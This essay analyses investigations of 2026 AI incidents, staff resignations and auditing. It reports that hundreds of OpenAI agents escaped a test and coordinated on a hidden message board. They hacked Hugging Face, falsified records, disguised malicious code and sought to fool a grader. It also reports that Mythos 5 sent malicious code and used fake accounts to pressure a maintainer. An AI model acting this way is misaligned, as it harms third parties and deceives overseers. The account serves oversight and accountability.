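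Hugging Face published a detailed post-mortem on July 27. Its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, described about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Some of this evidence came from logs that Hugging Face was lucky to retrieve, while stopping the intrusion, from an outside machine the agents had been using as a base. The company concluded that the only customer content the intruder had opened was five datasets that seemed connected to the cybersecurity test.

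A victim's logs are limited evidence even of what happened to the victim. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that finding no bulk extraction in the logs reviewed doesn't prove that no data was taken. Hugging Face also relied on OpenAI to explain how the agents had escaped from the test, since only OpenAI's records could show this. OpenAI also contributed to the post-mortem, so it wasn't purely an outsider's account.

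The logs gave the least evidence about motive. Hugging Face inferred that "the agent" was trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions. One of the employees who wrote the post-mortem said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had marked every destructive cloud command as a rehearsal. Forlini concluded that the models may not have thought of their work as cheating. That was reasonable given what anyone outside OpenAI could see at the time, but the agents' written reasoning later suggested that they did think of it as cheating.

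### What only OpenAI knew

OpenAI was under heavy pressure to say more. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described its president, Greg Brockman, dodging reporters' questions because the company was still investigating. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, urged OpenAI to adopt "radical transparency". When Hugging Face published its 23-page post-mortem, OpenAI added seven bullet points to an existing blog post.

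A fuller account took another month. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covers the August 26 release of OpenAI's 37-page report and a separate 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research.

| Account | Main records | Outside its reach or remit |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 27 | Its own server logs, plus some of the agents' logs from an outside machine | Events inside OpenAI, and motive except by inference |
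| OpenAI, August 26 | Training records, test records and security alerts | Hugging Face's internal records, unless Hugging Face shared them |
| METR and Redwood, August 26 | About 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board | OpenAI's training, safeguards and response |

The most damaging facts in OpenAI's report were warnings that the company itself had missed, none of which could have appeared in Hugging Face's logs:

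- In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal server. By about May 26 a team inside OpenAI had noticed this and had also seen agents reach the internet without permission.
- On June 27, an alert led staff to agents doing similar things during the cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the server. Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control, made repairs, and let the tests resume on July 7. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11.

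OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the messages. It also conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to act sooner. An outsider can't tell whether these admissions are complete, or why the person on call thought the test could continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, was disappointed that OpenAI said so little about its decision making and safety culture.

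OpenAI also claimed that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the attack. It had deliberately run the test without them to measure the models' full ability. After the incident, it built a new test and found that the models' tendency to break into systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and instructions that customers get. In another experiment, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run. OpenAI called these experiments preliminary.

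This may be the most important statement in the report for customers, and it is a safety claim like those in a system card. To judge it, a reader would need to know which runs OpenAI chose and how it counted an attempted break-in. It would also help to know whether agents that had spent days looking for ways around other controls would have done the same with these. Nobody outside OpenAI has published an answer. The METR and Redwood investigators thought one of the safeguards, the filters for dangerous cybersecurity work, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside their remit.

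### Six days inside OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood, under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and planned to spend two days at its offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, so they had six days in total, the last on August 16.

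The main terms were as follows.

- OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, and how they worked together. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the cybersecurity test had itself contributed to the misbehavior.
- The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
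- They could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had locked it away and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, though the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The private version of the report had more than 100.
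- OpenAI paid no fee, but it gave the investigators free use of a model, worth about $400,000.

These terms excluded much of what readers wanted to know. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the company's own investigation, or its plans to prevent another incident. They did not check OpenAI's report, which they hadn't seen before it came out. The period they covered began after the misbehavior in May and ended before the agents took over parts of OpenAI's own systems. They also did not investigate whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else.

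The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarizes METR's proposal for what such an investigation should cover, which METR published the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The central questions were what motives drove the misbehavior and how training and deployment had produced those motives. The agreement covered the motives but not the training. OpenAI discussed training in its own report, saying that it had sometimes rewarded agents for going out of bounds and that their probing of the systems around them had increased during part of one training run. This plausibly explains why the attack happened, but no outsider has checked it.

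The investigators also had to check whether OpenAI had given them enough data. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then asked for more and received roughly 200 others. During their second visit, they drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and found 15 that concerned the attack, but their transcripts included the agents that had written only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30%, so after two visits Wijk and colleagues had seen less than a third of the relevant activity.

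OpenAI then used a simple keyword search to select about 1,200 transcripts and gave them to the investigators, who already had some of them. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to a likely author. With one message in 100 untraced, up to about 5% of all the messages could still have come from agents outside the set. The check is also reliable only if OpenAI's copy of the message board was complete. But the gap was now small enough that a large part of the story was unlikely to remain hidden.

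The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying some of their own records. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, its readers would never have heard about this. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back and for confirming that its first selection was inadequate, but it could have declined. On August 3 the investigators had offered it a choice between supplying broader data and publishing with the gaps clearly marked. OpenAI at first chose to publish with the gaps because collecting the data would take too long.

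Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), so three people could not have read them in six days. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also one of the two models in the attack. One Sol agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. When an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, Sol's write-up did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

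The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They also thought the work would have been completely infeasible without AI help, which seems right. Hugging Face had faced a similar problem, but it could pick its own model. OpenAI, the company under investigation, provided the records, the model that read them, and the permission to run that model at high speed. A rival company's model could have reread a sample as a check, though OpenAI might well have refused to let its transcripts leave the company.

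### What the investigators established anyway

Despite these limits, the investigators changed how the public understood the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Arnold and Llerena note in a Guardian article, *OpenAI models went rogue. We urgently need a better ‘hugging face’ investigation*, that many people had until then assumed only one or two agents were involved. The investigators' report astonished Mowshowitz, who had thought that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what he already knew.

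The transcripts also showed that the agents understood what they were doing. Of 533 agents that had already spent some time on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, and Wijk and colleagues report that they did so recognizing it was outside their task and unethical. A search for agents that had tried to warn a human found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

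Hugging Face and OpenAI had each described an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they had already found another way to produce the right answers. But they believed that an automatic grader would read their records and fail them for cheating, so they looked for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI was not running such a grader, so the agents could have handed in their answers and got full marks.

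This explanation is more convincing than the first, because an agent that already has the answers has little reason to steal them. Hugging Face's evidence, the five datasets connected to the test, fits both explanations equally well, since the same files might contain solutions or clues about scoring. The agents' written reasoning distinguishes the two, but Hugging Face did not have it. OpenAI did, and still gave the simpler explanation. It may have been simplifying for its readers, and 700 agents may not all have had the same motive. But the motive matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions better would not have stopped agents that were looking for something else.

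The accounts also seem to conflict over the records themselves. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, in which an agent had inserted a false result. All were small, obvious trials, although a better forgery might have escaped notice. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different logs from the transcripts it gave the investigators, or if OpenAI meant that no agent had erased earlier entries, which the investigators didn't see happen either. But if the monitors rely on these transcripts, OpenAI's statement is wrong, and an outsider can't tell which is the case. The investigators had no chance to ask about it before both reports came out.

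Six days of access also wasn't enough to explain everything that happened within the agreed period. Early on July 12 many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that Sol had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the following day. Someone who had read only Hugging Face's account could easily have given its defenders most of the credit for ending an attack that was already fading.

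### "Excellent precedent" or no independence at all?

Wijk and colleagues wrote that the exercise set "an excellent precedent for independent third-party investigation". A reader commenting on the version they posted to the forum LessWrong replied that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". The reader argued that OpenAI could redact what it didn't like and, if the findings displeased it, could end the arrangement, stop providing free computing, or leave METR and Redwood out of the next investigation.

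The investigators had conceded much of this in a footnote. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting outsiders in, and they admitted that this had affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but they stood by their substantive claims.

OpenAI had power over the investigation, but it does not seem to have fully controlled what the investigators reported. On the day that OpenAI published its own account, Wijk and colleagues contradicted that account of the agents' motive and reported forged records that OpenAI had apparently denied. A company with full editorial control would presumably have prevented at least one of these. The investigators seem to have been reasonably free to reach their own conclusions, but much less free to choose what to investigate.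 As long as OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the early warnings were excluded, the investigators could not have produced a finding about them, however honest they were about the agents.

Whether the precedent is excellent depends on what the next company copies. In METR's earlier work, developers could often veto a whole report, and reviewers sometimes worked from a single document. OpenAI gave the investigators raw reasoning from more than a thousand runs and let them question nine of its researchers. If other companies do the same after their own incidents, outsiders will learn far more than they used to. But another company could cite this case as a reason to set the dates itself and leave its own conduct out.

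Other critics wanted the government to step in. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reported that senators were looking into the incident and noted how much METR and Redwood had been unable to cover. Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the main US law against computer break-ins. One of his readers replied that intent would be hard to prove and the case looked more like recklessness. A prosecutor can demand records, but only to decide whether someone broke the law, which might leave the engineering questions unanswered.

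Arnold and Llerena argued for an agency that could fully investigate AI incidents. A federal investigator with subpoena power, the legal right to demand documents and testimony, would not need an invitation. It could have asked for the training records from May and interviewed the person who let the test continue on June 27. It might also have ordered OpenAI to keep the main model available for testing, and it could have published its findings without worrying whether OpenAI would invite it back.

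Compelling disclosure also has drawbacks. OpenAI's researchers spoke freely to three invited visitors, but might say much less to a federal investigator with a lawyer in the room. A company that expects a subpoena may also write less down. METR and Redwood published 44 days after the attack ended, and a formal inquiry would probably take much longer. The agency would still have to find people who could interpret the transcripts, and it couldn't assume that every transcript was genuine.

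None of these drawbacks defeats the proposal, because the biggest weakness of the August investigation was its limited scope, which a subpoena would fix. An invited team could still do the fast first study. The federal investigator could then examine whatever the company had excluded, using the first report to decide what to ask for.

### Claude Mythos 5 and a tester with its own records

During the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute ran the test, so it didn't have to ask Anthropic for the records. Both published assessments in October, the institute in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and Anthropic in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

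The institute could rerun the scenario, which the investigators at OpenAI couldn't do. To test whether the model had attacked because it thought its target was imaginary, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often. Yet when the institute asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. So neither a mistake about the target nor ignorance of the harm seems to explain what it did. The model may still have thought the target was imaginary, though, because a model that suspects a test may not believe what the tester tells it.

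At OpenAI, the investigators could read the agents' written reasons for joining the attack, but without access to the main model they couldn't change one fact and see whether the agents still joined. Written reasoning can mislead, so the institute's replay tested the explanation more directly. For this kind of question, access to a working model may be more useful than another thousand transcripts.

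The institute also tried newer Claude models, which attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested. The drop in attacks could mean the models have better values or just that they are better at recognizing tests. The institute can't easily tell which from its records of their behavior, however good those records are. Anthropic is in a better position to tell because it knows how it trained each model and could look for a change in training that would explain the difference.

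Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", so the two organizations agree that something went badly wrong with the model and not only with the test. Anthropic also reported that the test had run with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Without internet access the model could not have reached a real project, and with safeguards on it might have refused to try. Both facts limit what customers can infer from the incident about the product they use. OpenAI made the same point about its own safeguards, but in Anthropic's case the institute could in principle repeat its scenario with the safeguards on, if Anthropic agreed, and find out whether they would have worked.

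Anthropic may have been frank partly because someone else had the transcripts, so a denial would not have lasted long. But OpenAI admitted to missed warnings that no outsider could have discovered, so companies evidently have other reasons to be candid. Some want to keep the trust of governments and customers, and some probably expect the facts to leak anyway.

Holding the records also gave the institute an insider's problem, because it was now the main source of evidence about its own mishap. In a test it ran, a model had reached the real world and done things to a stranger's project. The institute says no harm resulted, which is probably true. It has no product to sell, but it does have a reputation to protect and working relationships with the developers whose models it tests. A member of the public reading its claim is in much the same position as someone reading a system card. The project's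 maintainer, who knows what arrived and what happened to it, and Anthropic are best placed to dispute the claim.

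## Staff who resign or speak out

Somebody at OpenAI presumably knows why the on-call staff let the cybersecurity test continue in June. An employee who leaves or speaks out can tell the public such things without an audit or a subpoena. Few give details, because they have promised to keep the company's secrets. More often they offer an overall judgment, and readers have to decide how much weight to give it because of the speaker's job.

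### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of its system cards. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) credits him with the safety reports for 12 launches. His team turned test findings and release decisions into documents that the public could follow, and he was the main drafter of the second version of the company's safety framework. He resigned, and on October 3, 2026 he argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI's culture was not careful enough.

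OpenAI usually releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson called this trial and error and wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, where backup protections and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

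Some of his evidence was already public, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The rest came from his experience. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had kept aircraft flying safely or kept reactors from melting down. He and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. He called the industry's measures of how well AI systems match human values "coarse".

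OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. A spokesperson also promised tighter security in test environments, more work with outside evaluators and earlier monitoring. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had just shelved a new version of its Astra model that failed the company's own safety tests, which is a good example of holding a model back. But Robinson objected to relying on finding problems after they appear. He hadn't claimed that OpenAI never stops a release, and improvements made after an incident don't really answer his objection.

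The essay described working conditions that readers could not have learned about from a system card, which covers one model at a time. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI presented the model as its safest so far. Robinson could agree with that and still be worried, because a more capable model can fail less often but do more damage each time.

Press accounts of the essay mention no unpublished test result and no accusation that a card was false. The essay therefore gives readers little reason to doubt any particular number in the cards, but more reason to doubt that OpenAI's staff had time to question their testing methods. That fits what an expert told Staufer and colleagues about report writers running out of time.

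Robinson's claim about pace is also the easiest to corroborate. Earlier in 2026, after another head of safety left, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told Wired that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles had become much shorter. In remarks quoted by Gizmodo, he said this had created bigger coordination problems around safety than ever. The claim about colleagues is weaker, since OpenAI has thousands of employees and Robinson met only some of them. OpenAI could settle it by saying how many people it has hired from aviation or nuclear power.

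### Coxon, Hubinger and Bengio

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His post drew 104 million views, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026).

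*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon, the researcher who quit, thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide by themselves whether to build such systems.

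Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

The percentage got most of the attention, but the sentence about the plan is better evidence. Nobody can check a 10% chance of extinction, and well-informed people disagree widely about it. The News International reported that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, put the risk from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%. But the head of alignment science would know whether Anthropic has a plan, and he had no obvious commercial reason to deny having one.

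Hubinger's estimate is compatible with Anthropic's risk reports, which assess existing models. He judged current models low-risk, according to a September 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. But someone who read only the risk reports could easily have missed how worried one of the company's leading safety researchers was about the next ten years.

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further than Coxon and urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers. If many left, the public might gain some experienced evaluators, and the companies would find the departures hard to ignore. But the remaining staff would be less worried on average. If Anthropic then repeated its survey of 16 employees, the answers could look more reassuring even though the model was no safer. The companies would also lose some of the people most likely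 to insist on including awkward results in a system card. Robinson answered that he had been too busy to change much from the inside.

### Contracts and shares

Employees of AI companies promise to keep technical and commercial information confidential. Many also receive much of their pay as shares they can't freely sell, so a former employer can have power over most of their savings.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from saying that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance, refused to sign although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the reports, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for the provision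 on shares and said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

Such a non-disparagement clause restricts much more than confidentiality does. Robinson revealed no secret when he called the industry's measures coarse, but under the 2024 terms he could have lost his shares for saying so. The clause was itself secret, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were satisfied or because they were afraid. Longterm Wiki summarizes accounts from that spring in which departing staff described a culture that discouraged safety concerns.

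In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid staff to criticize them over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies to let staff criticize them openly as long as trade secrets were protected, and not to punish staff who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

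### Three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers had lost their jobs at OpenAI, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside safety group. The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, denied wrongdoing in an open letter a week later.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Korbak it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had worked across companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, with support from executives and board members, and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

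Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) relays Wang's account that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting and that she had asked to have it removed. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she said, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI said an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' safety work and denied that OpenAI had fired them for raising concerns. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports the same disagreement. OpenAI did not tell journalists which policies the researchers had broken or what information they had mishandled.

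Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified. OpenAI may have a good case that it can't explain without repeating the secrets it wants to protect, but a company that wanted to punish its critics could give the same explanation. Even if OpenAI was right, colleagues who don't know which conversation went too far may avoid outside evaluators altogether. That would be a serious loss, because METR's investigators depended on OpenAI's researchers to answer questions and point them to data. OpenAI could reduce the loss by publishing a rule about what staff may tell an invited evaluator, without discussing the three cases.

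### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives the letter's signatories part of what they wanted. It bars frontier developers from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk", or from retaliating against them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but doesn't have to show that the company broke a law. The act also protects reports of violations of the act itself.

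The act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague in a covered role who can investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and tell anyone who uses it, each month, what the company has done in response.

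Journalists, METR and the readers of The Atlantic are not on that list. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak only for what he told METR, this part of the act would probably not protect him. Balesni's conversations with executives and board members come closer to qualifying, if they concerned a danger of the required kind. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he may not have counted as a covered employee. Robinson's main complaint, that a culture isn't careful enough, would be hard to present as a specific and substantial danger.

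An employee who gets to court has an advantage, because once they show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. In such a case, OpenAI would have to give a judge the kind of explanation it declined to give journalists.

The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act. The directive can also protect people who go public, for instance if an earlier report led to no appropriate action or if the public is in imminent danger. It therefore allows disclosure to a wider audience than California's list of recipients, but the disclosure must still concern a breach of the law.

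### The certainty trough

*Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie's history of nuclear missile guidance, makes employees' doubts less surprising. MacKenzie found that the engineers who designed and tested guidance systems had some doubts about the missiles' accuracy because they knew how many assumptions the accuracy figures depended on. Officials who were committed to the missiles but had not produced the figures had the fewest doubts. People who were alienated from the missile programs or committed to a rival technology, such as the bomber, had the greatest doubts.

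Uncertainty about a piece of knowledge is fairly high among the people who produce it, lower among people somewhat removed from its production, and highest among those furthest from it. The certainty trough is named for the dip this makes when uncertainty is plotted against distance from the producers.

The recent cases fit this only partly. Hubinger works close to the evidence and speaks openly about what Anthropic doesn't know, while OpenAI's spokesperson sounded confident that the company could manage its models. Sounding confident is part of a spokesperson's job, so it may reveal little about what anyone at OpenAI believes. Some executives also sound worried. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down, and Altman backed the plan, according to Constantin.

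Robinson wrote up other people's tests, which should put him nearer the trough than the testers, yet he came to doubt the measures. Perhaps he learned what the testers were unsure about from years of asking them what their results meant. Collins and Evans would call this interactional expertise.

People who resign can't really test MacKenzie's idea, because they may count as producers of knowledge before they leave and as alienated afterwards, and he would expect doubt from both groups. A fairer test would be to ask a developer's testers, its sales staff and its outside critics the same narrow question in private. Larkspur, for example, could ask all three groups how likely it is that better elicitation would raise its model's score from 30 to above 50.

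### Borrowed prestige

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described the Matthew effect, which he named after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, and other scientists pay more attention to what they publish. In one of his examples, the celebrated physicist Lord Rayleigh submitted a paper that was missing his name. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, but found merit in it after learning who wrote it.

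In an experiment published in 2022, Jürgen Huber and colleagues tested how an author's name affects peer review by sending one economics paper to several hundred reviewers. When the paper showed only the name of Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, 23% recommended rejection. With no name, 48% did, and with only the name of Smith's little-known coauthor, 65% did. These reviewers were specialists who could read the argument themselves, so readers who can't judge a safety claim on its merits probably rely on names even more.

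AI companies benefit from their reputation for expertise, and so do people who leave them. Stein-Perlman had documented weak tests in detail more than a year before Robinson's essay, but presumably for a far smaller audience than The Atlantic's. Few people would have noticed Coxon's post if Coxon had never worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. So when a former employee says that a company isn't competent to manage its own technology, people listen partly because they admire the company for hiring only the best.

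News coverage tends to add to a departing employee's prestige. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) accurately reported that Robinson had led transparency work on the safety team, but Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, called him the company's former safety lead. Chen's headline also presented an argument mainly about culture as a call for regulation, although Robinson did want stronger outside incentives.

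Personal reputation also matters. When the essay appeared, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) described Robinson as one of the wisest and most principled people he knew, and said Robinson's decision to leave was a reason to take action. This is what Goldman calls a third party's appraisal. It is useful to people who trust Matias, but it concerns Robinson's character and adds no evidence about OpenAI.

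Relying on a former employee's job title is still reasonable when the job let that person observe what they describe. Robinson was in a good position to see whether his colleagues had time to think, and Coxon could report what researchers said to one another about competitors, but neither job gave them any special ability to predict human extinction.

### Reasons for caution

People who resign in public are self-selected. Among hundreds of employees, a few will be unusually worried, and they are the most likely to leave and say why. They may also have seen only one team's work. Others leave for reasons unrelated to safety. In February 2026 the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reported her resignation alongside the departures of two xAI co-founders, whose farewells sounded friendly. Gizmodo listed years of turnover among OpenAI's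 safety leaders but found no direct evidence that the latest one left because the company was cutting safety procedures.

How much an outsider can learn from one resignation depends on how free employees are to speak. Suppose Larkspur has 200 safety staff. If the company is careful, 10 of them think it is reckless, and if it is reckless, 120 do. Suppose also that each worried person independently has a 10% chance of resigning in public this year. The chance of at least one public resignation is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, if Larkspur is careful, and almost 100% if it is reckless. A public resignation alone is therefore very weak evidence of recklessness, since it raises the odds by a factor of only about 1.5.

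Now suppose strict contracts cut the chance that a worried person resigns in public to 1%. The chance of at least one public resignation in a year becomes about 10% if Larkspur is careful and 70% if it is reckless, so a resignation raises the odds of recklessness by a factor of about seven. Silence becomes much weaker evidence of safety. A year without a public resignation would almost prove that Larkspur was careful under the freer rules, but under the strict ones it raises the odds of that by a factor of only three. A reader who doesn't know about the contracts will find the silence far too reassuring.

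Real employees influence one another, so resignations come in clusters and each one after the first adds less evidence than this calculation implies. The share of staff who leave can be more informative than a single dramatic exit. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 OpenAI staff working on the safety of very advanced AI, only about 16 remained by August 2024. He described people "individually giving up" rather than acting together. But this count came from a former employee, and it doesn't show how many of the roughly 14 who left did so because they were worried.

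Employees who stay may disagree with those who leave. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed around the time of the 2024 letter that most OpenAI employees seemed content and that jobs there were still highly sought after. Their contentment is consistent with knowing something reassuring, but also with having shares to protect.

Coxon and Hubinger disagreed more about what to do than about the facts. Both thought AI could kill everyone, and Hubinger conceded that Anthropic wasn't clearly on track to prevent it. Coxon left, while Hubinger stayed at a company he believed was trying its best. Whether a worried researcher does more good inside such a company depends partly on confidential matters, such as how often managers change a decision after an objection. But it also depends largely on how rival companies and governments would respond if safety-minded people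 stopped taking part, and outsiders can argue about that without having worked at Anthropic.

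## The search for independent auditors in late 2026

Four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies. By early December six companies had agreed to hire external auditors before the end of the year. A company can give auditors access quickly, but it is much harder to find people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them and don't depend on the companies that build them.

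### From an essay to a deadline

Amodei's essay of September 12 urged AI companies to slow down how fast they improve their models, and proposed embedded evaluators so that others could verify a slowdown. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day, promising evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

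The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of twelve research organizations that includes METR, answered on September 18 with an open letter. More than 100 people signed it, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for at least five things:

1. Evaluators have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Frontier developers don't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
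2. Each company embeds several organizations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, subject only to a time-limited redaction process, and can speak to the company's board without a filter.
4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a conclusion.
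5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, including candid one-on-one conversations with employees.

The first condition allows payment as long as it doesn't depend on the findings. The letter leaves open where the protected funding should come from.

OpenAI published its own terms four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas to assess and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is sensible for a security hole that someone else could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a bad argument in a risk report, which nobody could use to attack the company.

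On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether their controls work. But *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the Accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest.

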